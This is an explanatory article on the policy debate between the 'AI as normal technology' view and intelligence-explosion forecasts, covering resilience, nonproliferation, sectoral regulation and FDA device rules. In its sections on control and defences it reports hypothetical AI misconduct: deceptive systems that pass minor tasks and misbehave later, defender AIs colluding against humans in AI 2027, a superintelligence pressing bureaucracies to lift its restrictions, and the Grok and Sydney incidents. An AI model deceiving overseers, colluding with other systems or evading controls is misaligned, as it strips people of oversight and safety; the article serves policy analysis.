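# Policy programs of the "AI as normal technology" view and of intelligence-explosion views

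## Two forecasts and the policies they call for

Since 2025, much of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) policy has stemmed from disagreement about how fast AI will advance and affect society. Some researchers hold the normal technology view, which regards AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades and think people can keep it under control. Others hold the intelligence-explosion view. They think that automating AI research could produce very rapid gains in capability, and that most of the danger would arise inside AI companies.

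Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the normal technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes month by month how an intelligence explosion might unfold at a fictional American company.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm, limit it and recover. They would leave most rules on AI to the authorities that oversee medicine, aviation, finance and other fields where it is used, an approach known as sectoral regulation. People who expect an intelligence explosion focus first on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They call for oversight of those companies, control of the chips they need, and agreements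 between countries.

### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into stages, each with its own speed. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Application, which they call innovation, is the building of products, such as coding assistants. Diffusion is the spread of those products through workplaces and institutions, which often have to change their structure, habits and rules to benefit. In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers that the slowest part, the reorganisation of work, had not really started even among software engineers, who took up AI tools early. The talk appeared in the pair's newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

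"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. The gains came once they reorganized the factory around the production line, which also meant managing, hiring and training workers differently.

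Caution slows progress further where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice and correction, but the process has taken more than two decades because each round puts people at risk on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data in effect contained the answer.

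Early figures on use fit the pattern. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who supports the normal technology view, cited 2025 figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used the company's reasoning models on a given day.

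Numbers like these can change quickly, so the case depends mainly on the comparison with older technologies. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests two objections that believers in short timelines might raise to that comparison. Factories had to adapt to electricity, but a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job. Firms or countries that adopt AI early might also force their more cautious rivals to follow.

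### Recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design still better machines. In this loop, now called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. If nothing stopped it, the loop would lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

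AI improves because companies use more compute (the chips and processing that train and run a model) and because researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit each with about half of current progress. They define an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which covers algorithms only. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI assistance makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. If the multiplier reaches 10 while compute grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal. Better algorithms also produce AIs that are better at research, which raises the multiplier further. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027.

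A high multiplier does not remove the limits of research. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and ordinary research could manage five to ten more halvings before reaching diminishing returns and physical limits. With a multiplier of 100, researchers would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days instead of five to ten years.

Most doubts about this picture concern compute. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, sets out the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If smarter AI has to wait for more chips, and more chips have to wait for automated factories, AI improves gradually over decades. Alexander's side replies that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they have. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. The scenario makes some allowance for this: a workforce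 equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. The right size for this allowance is an empirical question, and the length of any explosion depends heavily on it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated in *Takeoff Forecast* that, assuming no growth in training compute, about a year would pass between an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding and superintelligence, with wide error margins. Legislatures and treaty negotiators often need longer than that. They may also start late because of internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work, including AI research, before releasing it publicly or without ever doing so. If a company keeps its best systems for its own research, the public, most officials and allied governments have to judge AI by weaker ones.

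Forecasts of when this might begin have moved later and then earlier. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. That December, the same group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

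The main reason for the November revision was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the frontier developer Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment still gives real support to the first link in the loop, that AI speeds up AI research. It gives weaker support to an explosion because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear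 right answers, although METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan had already warned against reading too much into Anthropic's own figures on automation, arguing that a company can hand every well-specified task to AI and still depend on people for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. In his July keynote, he argued that even completed self-improvement would not by itself bring superintelligence, because many limits lie outside the laboratory, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials that a new medical treatment can need. But he also said that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were less guarded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they expected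 the framework to survive self-improvement too.

### Four questions that lead from forecast to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger from AI arises in use, because people have to deploy a system before it can help or harm anyone. In their view, the many steps between a new capability and its effects give institutions many chances to intervene. If a faulty diagnostic tool injures patients in a hospital, for example, the medical regulator is the obvious authority. If an intelligence explosion is possible, the danger starts earlier, before any customer has used the model. Spies could steal it, or it could begin working against its developer's intentions while doing the developer's research. A law that takes effect only on release would miss both cases, so people who fear them want governments to know what happens inside AI companies.

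The time available to react matters just as much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasts of AI progress, debated this with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She fears that companies will use AI almost entirely for more AI research, so that the rest of the world sees little effect for a few years and then a great deal at once. Narayanan predicts gradual effects on the rest of the world whatever happens inside the companies. If he is right, governments can gather evidence, respond to early harms and correct their mistakes. If Cotra is right, safeguards have to be in place before the evidence is complete, or governments have to gain time through pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance.

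Narayanan objects that if a danger with no observable warning signs justified costly measures, so would the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra asked him to suppose that a controlled trial showed AI helping random high-school students make smallpox. He granted that some version of a pause could then be warranted, if the evidence was compelling and freely available models lagged behind the best ones. Cotra then asked what he would conclude if AI companies were rapidly giving their own systems broad authority over teams, purchases and large sums of money. He replied that this would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

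The two sides disagree most deeply about whether ordinary methods can keep powerful AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that even a very capable system has power only over what people connect it to, and that engineers have long restricted such power with audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and access limited to what a task requires. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that these methods will hold once a system outperforms its supervisors, because developers can train a model to follow rules but cannot check whether it has adopted them or only learned to appear to.

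If ordinary controls are enough, inspections, product standards and liability for damage will govern AI roughly as they govern aircraft. If those controls fail, the safer course is to hold back the most capable systems until someone finds better methods. No company or country wants to do that alone, so supporters of this course also call for international agreements and for verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. Newman points out that the normal technology view depends on people choosing to keep humans in the loop despite the temptation to remove them. The view's forecast could therefore fail because of bad decisions, even if its account of technology is correct.

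The last disagreement is about how widely powerful AI should be available. Narayanan and Kapoor think wide access mostly helps defenders. A software maker with a powerful AI can find and repair flaws in its own code before an attacker discovers them, and a society that meets weak models first can build up protection against stronger ones. They therefore favour competition, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Cotra is unsure that defenders will keep the advantage, because powerful AI systems that worked against human intentions might cooperate, and defenders could not then rely on some systems to restrain the others. If they did cooperate, wide access would spread the danger, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. This concern supports nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example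 through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that both policies carry risks. Open models could unleash a superintelligence if one is possible, while restrictions would concentrate the market and leave many products exposed to the flaws of a single model.

### The range within each view

Both views cover a range of opinions. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the scenario roughly an "80th percentile fast" one and placed his own median later, as did others on the team. According to the introduction to Naam's skeptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. A person can doubt an explosion without accepting the whole normal technology view, for example by expecting steady progress in the laboratory but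 an unusually fast spread of AI. The journalist Derek Thompson ranks the Princeton essay among the best writing on AI but still asks what happens if it is wrong.

People who expect an intelligence explosion also disagree about what to do about it. Some strategists argue for a race, modeled on the Manhattan Project, because they expect the first country to reach a certain level of AI to gain the rewards. Narayanan rejects this because the rewards depend on diffusion, which a country cannot achieve just by reaching a milestone in the laboratory. Lifland and colleagues also expect rapid self-improvement, but they call for an industry-wide pause or substantial pacing, followed by an international agreement. Their disagreement with the strategists who favor a race is largely about control. A lead is useful only if the leader can direct the AI it has built, and Lifland and colleagues think companies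 are not on course to manage that.

The normal technology view is compatible with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor call the trade-off between regulation and diffusion false. They note that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs. They also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI and protection for whistleblowers. By September 2026 Narayanan had gone further, writing that people could lose control at the point of fully closed-loop self-improvement, when no human bottleneck is left. He argued that this is a better target for regulation than thresholds of training compute, which count the operations used to train a model.

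## The resilience program of "AI as Normal Technology"

Part IV of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives governments advice based on the normal technology view. It opens with a dilemma in which central control and wide access each guard against one danger but worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about a runaway superintelligence than about people who use AI for their own ends, whether terrorists or companies that widen inequality, so they lean towards wide access.

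"AI as Normal Technology" doubts that compromise can resolve the policy disagreement between the two views, although a few measures, such as transparency, help whichever view is right. It also rejects estimates of the probability of catastrophe as a guide to policy. It favours policies that people with very different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. It argues that resilience meets both conditions.

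### Four ways to govern a new technology

The essay takes its list of four approaches to governing emerging technologies from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals an AI tool that drafts prescriptions. Under risk analysis, a regulator estimates how often and how badly the tool will err, and sets conditions accordingly. Under precaution, the regulator keeps the tool off the market until the company shows that it is safe. Under liability, patients harmed by the tool can sue. Under resilience, hospitals prepare for some errors. A pharmacist checks unusual doses, staff report mistakes to a shared system, and the hospital can quickly return to its old procedure.

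Risk analysis and precaution both depend on knowing the dangers in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that this makes them a poor fit for AI. Developers have missed failures that look obvious in hindsight. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected users to exchange more than a few messages with it.

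Effects on society are even harder to foresee. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they link to flattering chatbots, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026, which was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded.

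Liability requires less foresight, and "AI as Normal Technology" rates it higher, but liability works badly when nobody can prove what caused a harm. Investigators can usually trace the fault in a car crash, but researchers still dispute how social media feeds, which also run on a kind of AI, have affected society. The threat of lawsuits can also deter developers from making useful products.

Marchant and Stevens define resilience, at its simplest, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change a lot under stress as long as it keeps its core functions and values. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this idea to harms and shocks. A harm is an accident or attack that does damage. A shock is a sudden change that may or may not do damage, such as the theft of a model's weights or the release of an open-weight model with abilities that attackers previously lacked. Resilience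 means making shocks less likely to lead to harm and limiting the harm that still occurs. Most of this work happens before anything goes wrong. Resilience also suits slow institutions, because a government that has strengthened its general defences has less need to pass a new law for every new model.

The Flash Crash of 2010 shows how institutions can learn from a failure. Share prices fell suddenly, probably in part because of automated trading. The market recovered, and the crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt the market when prices move too fast. The argument for resilience depends on most AI failures being survivable in the same way.

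### The four categories of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four categories and describe three as "no regret" policies that should be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

The broadest category is the resilience of society as a whole. Governments should protect the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets. AI is only one of the shocks that modern societies face, so this work would be useful even if the forecasts about AI were wrong.

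Another of the essay's categories builds the knowledge and institutions that specific defences depend on. Governments would hire more technical experts, fund research on risks, cooperate internationally and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. The category also includes public education about AI and efforts to rebuild trust within a divided AI community.

The remaining no-regret measures are direct defences, including early warning systems, protection against risks researchers have already identified, and incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI. Developers or users would have to report adverse events, much as drug companies report side effects. The law would protect outside researchers who look for flaws, as well as whistleblowers.

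The two camps disagree about the fourth category, which contains measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments would promote competition, including through open-weight models, and make AI widely available for defence. They would also spread oversight among several regulators, ideally with some competition between them. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously for now and to get better at changing course in case AI develops differently.

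That advice fits some of the measures better than others, because a government can merge its regulators again or withdraw a subsidy but cannot undo an open release. A government would also need some sign that it should change course. The essay names how quickly people adopt new AI applications as a key figure to watch, but an intelligence explosion inside a company might barely affect that figure until it was far advanced.

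The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also supports the no-regret measures. Its main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), endorses transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and calls the two Princeton researchers "maybe 75% allies". It objects to the fourth category, to the rejection of nonproliferation and, above all, to the assumption that resilience would be enough.

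### Better evidence as a goal of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to go on disagreeing about AI risk, so they want governments to produce better evidence themselves. They think officials weighing a policy should consider what they would learn from it, along with its other benefits and drawbacks. Open-weight models help produce evidence because outside researchers can examine them, though the owners of closed models can more easily monitor how people use them.

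Researchers have studied at length what attackers could do with AI models, but "AI as Normal Technology" points out that they know little about how criminals and hostile states actually use AI. The AI Incident Database collects real failures, but it draws on news reports, so it reflects what journalists find and consider newsworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor want to fund research to fill this gap. Where money is not enough, they propose "evidence-seeking policies", rules that make information about AI use, risks and failures public.

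"AI as Normal Technology" also suggests that officials tell researchers which kinds of evidence would change a decision. One useful standard is marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. Researchers with opposing views could design studies together, so that neither side can easily dismiss the result.

Social media shows what can happen without such evidence. Its harms were hard to attribute, the research remained inconclusive, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble transport, where the cause of an accident is usually clear. For uses that resemble social media, it would be too late to start collecting data once the harm was obvious.

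The AI Futures Project disputes one premise of the funding proposal, the essay's complaint that AI safety research neglects the normal technology view. It counted papers at major AI conferences and found that work on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbers work on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. This is a good answer to the general complaint, but the specific gap remains, because a paper on bias in hiring software provides no evidence about how fraudsters use chatbots.

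### The argument against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation, with limited exceptions. They grant that it appeals to anyone who fears a superintelligence, since a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. Their argument against it has five main premises, and only some of them hold regardless of how fast AI advances.

"AI as Normal Technology" first argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organisations have published complete code, data and training methods for such models, and the cost of training even a leading model is insignificant for a state or a very rich company. Preventing all of them from building one would take unprecedented international coordination. The premise that knowledge is widespread describes the situation in 2025, and it depends on the best methods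 continuing to spread. The essay mentions signs that the industry is moving away from open sharing. In an intelligence explosion, the gap in knowledge between the leading company and everyone else could widen sharply, because its AI systems might make years of discoveries in a few months.

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability, so a barrier that excludes almost everyone today will exclude fewer people each year. Both sides can accept that trend, which self-improvement would probably accelerate, but they disagree about the value of delay. Two years of restriction would matter little for a technology that spreads over decades, but if superintelligence were two years away, the same delay might give researchers their only chance to learn how to control it.

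Narayanan and Kapoor argue that enforcement would have to become harsher as training gets cheaper. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors can monitor a few giant data centres, but they would have to watch far more sites as costs fall, until only "draconian" measures would work. Their reasoning holds for a policy that tries to keep a fixed capability out of circulation forever. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can raise its threshold as the technology advances and leave older models alone. But it still has to deal with any capability that remains dangerous as it ages, so raising the threshold only delays the problem.

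The fourth premise concerns single points of failure, such as a flaw in one model that many products rely on. In the 2000s, worms spread through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran the same software. A society that relied on restriction would also be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights or an adversary trained its own model. This reasoning does not depend on slow progress. But having a variety of suppliers protects people only if their models fail in different ways. If every developer used similar training methods and none could make a very capable system reliable, more suppliers would add little safety.

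The last premise is that restriction would hurt safety research, because only employees of a few companies would have deep access to the best models. This harm would occur under either forecast, but it would be greater in a fast takeoff, when mistakes inside those companies would matter most. It is a stronger argument against secrecy than against licences, because a licence could require a company to give outside researchers access.

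Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence is imminent. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against discrimination by AI systems, a harm that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, would meet the same standard. The challenge is fair, because people also dispute what counts as bias and how far the state should go to prevent it. If the standard rules out only restrictions that lack a good public justification, then the two sides are back to disputing the evidence for each danger.

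Narayanan and Kapoor treat nonproliferation as a mindset as well as a set of laws. People with this mindset put control at the highest level available, with governments or model developers, while a resilience approach puts it as low as possible, with the companies and people who use the system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to some safety measures that involve no law. For example, a developer might give a chatbot access to a user's search history so that it can better judge whether a request is malicious. A developer might also run whole "AI organizations" of many cooperating agents under its own control instead of placing agents within existing institutions. Such measures give AI systems more information, autonomy and organisational ability, which are sources of the power that the measures' designers fear.

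The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that wider access makes it easier to respond to surprises. After an attack, for example, a government could tighten sanctions on foreign terrorist groups more quickly in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Resilience can mean that the authorities are able to stop a particular actor, which is easier in a concentrated system, or that the system keeps working after one part fails, which is more likely in a dispersed one. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are mostly about keeping a system working, but a government facing a runaway AI would need to be able to stop it.

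The same reply calls one part of the essay a "strawman". The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, and that hardly any safety group does, if any. It expects the largest companies to reach a dangerous level of capability long before open projects, and most efforts to regulate AI safety have included exceptions for open source. It says real nonproliferation mostly means rules for corporations or treaties between countries. This weakens the essay's case where the essay treats open models as the main target. The objections to licences and export controls still stand, because both can entrench companies that already have licences or chips.

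### Whether there would be time

The AI Futures Project disagrees mainly about speed. Writing in 2025, it expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years and to emerge with abilities that would overturn most assumptions about what AI cannot do. Resilience takes time to build because governments have to recruit experts, owners of old infrastructure have to repair it, and regulators have to see enough incidents to learn from them. If about a year separates fully automated coding from superintelligence, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, a program that started when the danger became obvious would come too late.

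Narayanan and Kapoor generally argue that slow diffusion delays AI's effects. The AI Futures Project replies that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most in its scenario. The companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models, so ordinary barriers to adoption barely apply to their use of AI for AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Their critics consider this a serious omission, because armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, and governments may hesitate to restrain their own suppliers.

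Outside those groups, the AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, and "AI as Normal Technology" had already argued that occasional use adds up to few working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours can be a poor measure, since an official could take a disastrous policy from a chatbot in a single session.

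The doctors' use of chatbots creates a more specific problem for resilience, because it mostly began without any decision by a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, but an institution cannot test a tool it does not know its staff are using. Even a company's own checks can fail. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The incident shows how careless deployment can be, but X survived it easily, which is roughly what one would expect on the normal technology view for a failure of that size.

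By late 2026 some prominent researchers thought superintelligence might be very close. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His proposal assumes that the most valuable knowledge is not yet widespread, which contradicts the first premise of the case against nonproliferation.

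*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, though Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. All these numbers are personal judgements of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to base policy on. A reader who gives them some weight still has to ask which parts of the resilience program would still work on a short timetable.

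Rules on transparency and whistleblowers could take effect fairly quickly, but rebuilding the free press or training a generation of regulators would take longer. A short timetable favours whatever governments can put in place soon, and it makes any measure that slows the technology itself more valuable. It doesn't automatically favour nonproliferation, since licensing systems and treaties also take years to negotiate and enforce.

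The AI Futures Project also argues for preparing early even if its timetable is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for what comes after their own forecast to predicting electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. Their critics point to antibiotic resistance and climate change, two slow problems that earlier generations could have reduced with little effort. Both comparisons have a weakness, since people could train engineers without knowing what electricity would be, and the case for saving antibiotics rested on a danger that doctors could already observe.

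### Whether the defences would hold

More time would not help if the defences failed against a sufficiently capable opponent. "AI as Normal Technology" proposes putting the main protection downstream of the model, where attacks do their damage. A chatbot asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but spam filters and secure browsers can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

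Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Hardened infrastructure would limit the damage in that case too. Organisations also give a system minor tasks before important ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at the minor ones. A deceptive system might do those well and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem and think defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect lies.

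The AI Futures Project values such controls while AI remains close to human ability. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive by giving people time to find something better. The group expects these methods to fail beyond that level, and explains why with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided computer security into two cases: the adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or it isn't. A good password is enough to stop most people, but nothing is enough to stop Mossad.

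Everyday cybersecurity relies on assumptions that would not hold against a hostile superintelligence. A company knows that its spam filter is not working against it, can expect attackers to spend only so much effort on one target, and can count on courts and police to remain in place whatever a hacker does. Intelligence agencies cannot assume that their own staff are loyal, so they put much of their effort into checking. The AI Futures Project wants AI developers to give alignment the same priority.

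Disloyal AIs would also undermine the plan to arm defenders with AI, as Cotra feared. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. The AI Futures Project concedes that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned, but it fears that alignment will be so difficult that all of them will be.

These arguments show what would follow if AI became far more capable than people, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will in the sense that matters. They compare AI with humans who also have AI, and don't think it is useful to call the machine alone more intelligent. They made the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They suggest that people are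 already close to the limit that chance allows in both areas.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason to place the limit there. Forecasting has improved within living memory, from professional pundits to the "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and then to teams with better ways of combining their judgements. At any of those stages, an observer might have thought the current best was the maximum. The group admits that forecasting may be close to its ceiling, but claims that at least some important skills are not. That seems hard to deny, but the size of the remaining gap is unknown, and the whole argument about Mossad depends on the gap being large.

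Narayanan's broader reply rests on the distinction between capability and power. On the podcast *Hard Fork*, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), he described the environment in which people deploy a system as "something that we control". His critics expect a superintelligence to change that environment, for example by influencing bureaucracies to remove the rules that restrict it. People could still refuse, but the safeguard would then work only if they refused every time.

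The two sides also differ over how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero, and they think further research could settle whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude with early March 2020, when some observers doubted that COVID-19 would become a disaster because most alarming trends fade. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the best moment to act had passed. The comparison is weaker against "AI as Normal Technology" than against people who use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, because the essay recommends research, early warning and readiness to change course, though it would leave the strongest precautions until later.

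### Narayanan's position in 2026

In a keynote in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan allowed that AI self-improvement might break the pattern on which his and Kapoor's framework rests, an exception the two had not made in 2025. According to the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, he took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

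That reassurance is about jobs, and it is weaker on the question of control. Replacing a workforce means changing thousands of organisations, but Christiano's scenario needs much less outside cooperation. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could acquire abilities that would leave people little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

Narayanan defended the normal technology view again in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein introduced the view as the case that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map. The distinction between intelligence and power in the episode's title is what allows the resilience program to focus on deployment rather than capabilities.

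The exception Narayanan made in July is hard to base policy on, because an intelligence explosion might never produce a visible break. The AI Futures Project agrees with the original essay that automation of AI research will increase gradually. It compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. A government waiting for a discontinuity could fail to act until progress was too fast to respond to.

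Narayanan's September note offered a more definite marker, the point at which AI systems improve themselves without any human bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that such full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and would make securing and monitoring AI systems much more important. It would happen inside a company, so figures on public adoption would not reveal it. Governments would have to learn of it through transparency rules, early warning systems and whistleblowers. The resilience program already includes these measures, but they would need to cover the company's own research as well as its products.

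## Regulating AI by sector and speeding its adoption

Alongside resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulating AI by sector, and they want the authorities in each sector to write rules that help useful AI spread. Both proposals follow from their account of diffusion, which implies that regulators should examine AI where people use it and that a technology that spreads slowly may need help.

### Why the rules apply to uses

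A model that transcribes scanned benefit applications can do little worse than misread a name. If an agency lets the same model decide who receives benefits, an error can leave a family without an income. The risk comes mainly from the task, which the model's developer often doesn't know. The developer sells access to other companies that build products for agencies, banks and hospitals. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that a law that ignores these differences could give developers duties they cannot perform, because nobody can list in advance every setting where customers will use a general-purpose model. A hospital, however, knows who its patients are, which staff check the output and what happens when the output is wrong.

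Most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the common description of AI as a "wild west". Aviation regulators, for example, have held AI to existing safety standards, and airlines and manufacturers comply because the regulators can penalise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed case is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close the service. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause commercial success, but the evidence comes from only a handful of companies, which also differed in money and experience, so it can't establish this. Cruise's case supports the narrower point that a regulator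 has real power over a company that needs its permission to operate, though many fields that AI is entering don't require such a licence.

### Medical AI as a worked example

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and a manufacturer usually needs its authorisation before selling a device that poses more than a low risk. A device similar to one already on the market can go through 510(k) clearance, and a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

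This system suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining, because a significant change to a device ordinarily requires a new submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without seeking separate authorisation for each one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

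Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test cases does not fall. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours too, it would have to go back to the FDA. The agency first finalized the guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

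The FDA's list of AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them used generative AI or a large language model, although ChatGPT had been released almost four years earlier. FDA authorization is the main route into American medicine, and this delay is much what the normal technology view would predict for a field where mistakes can kill.

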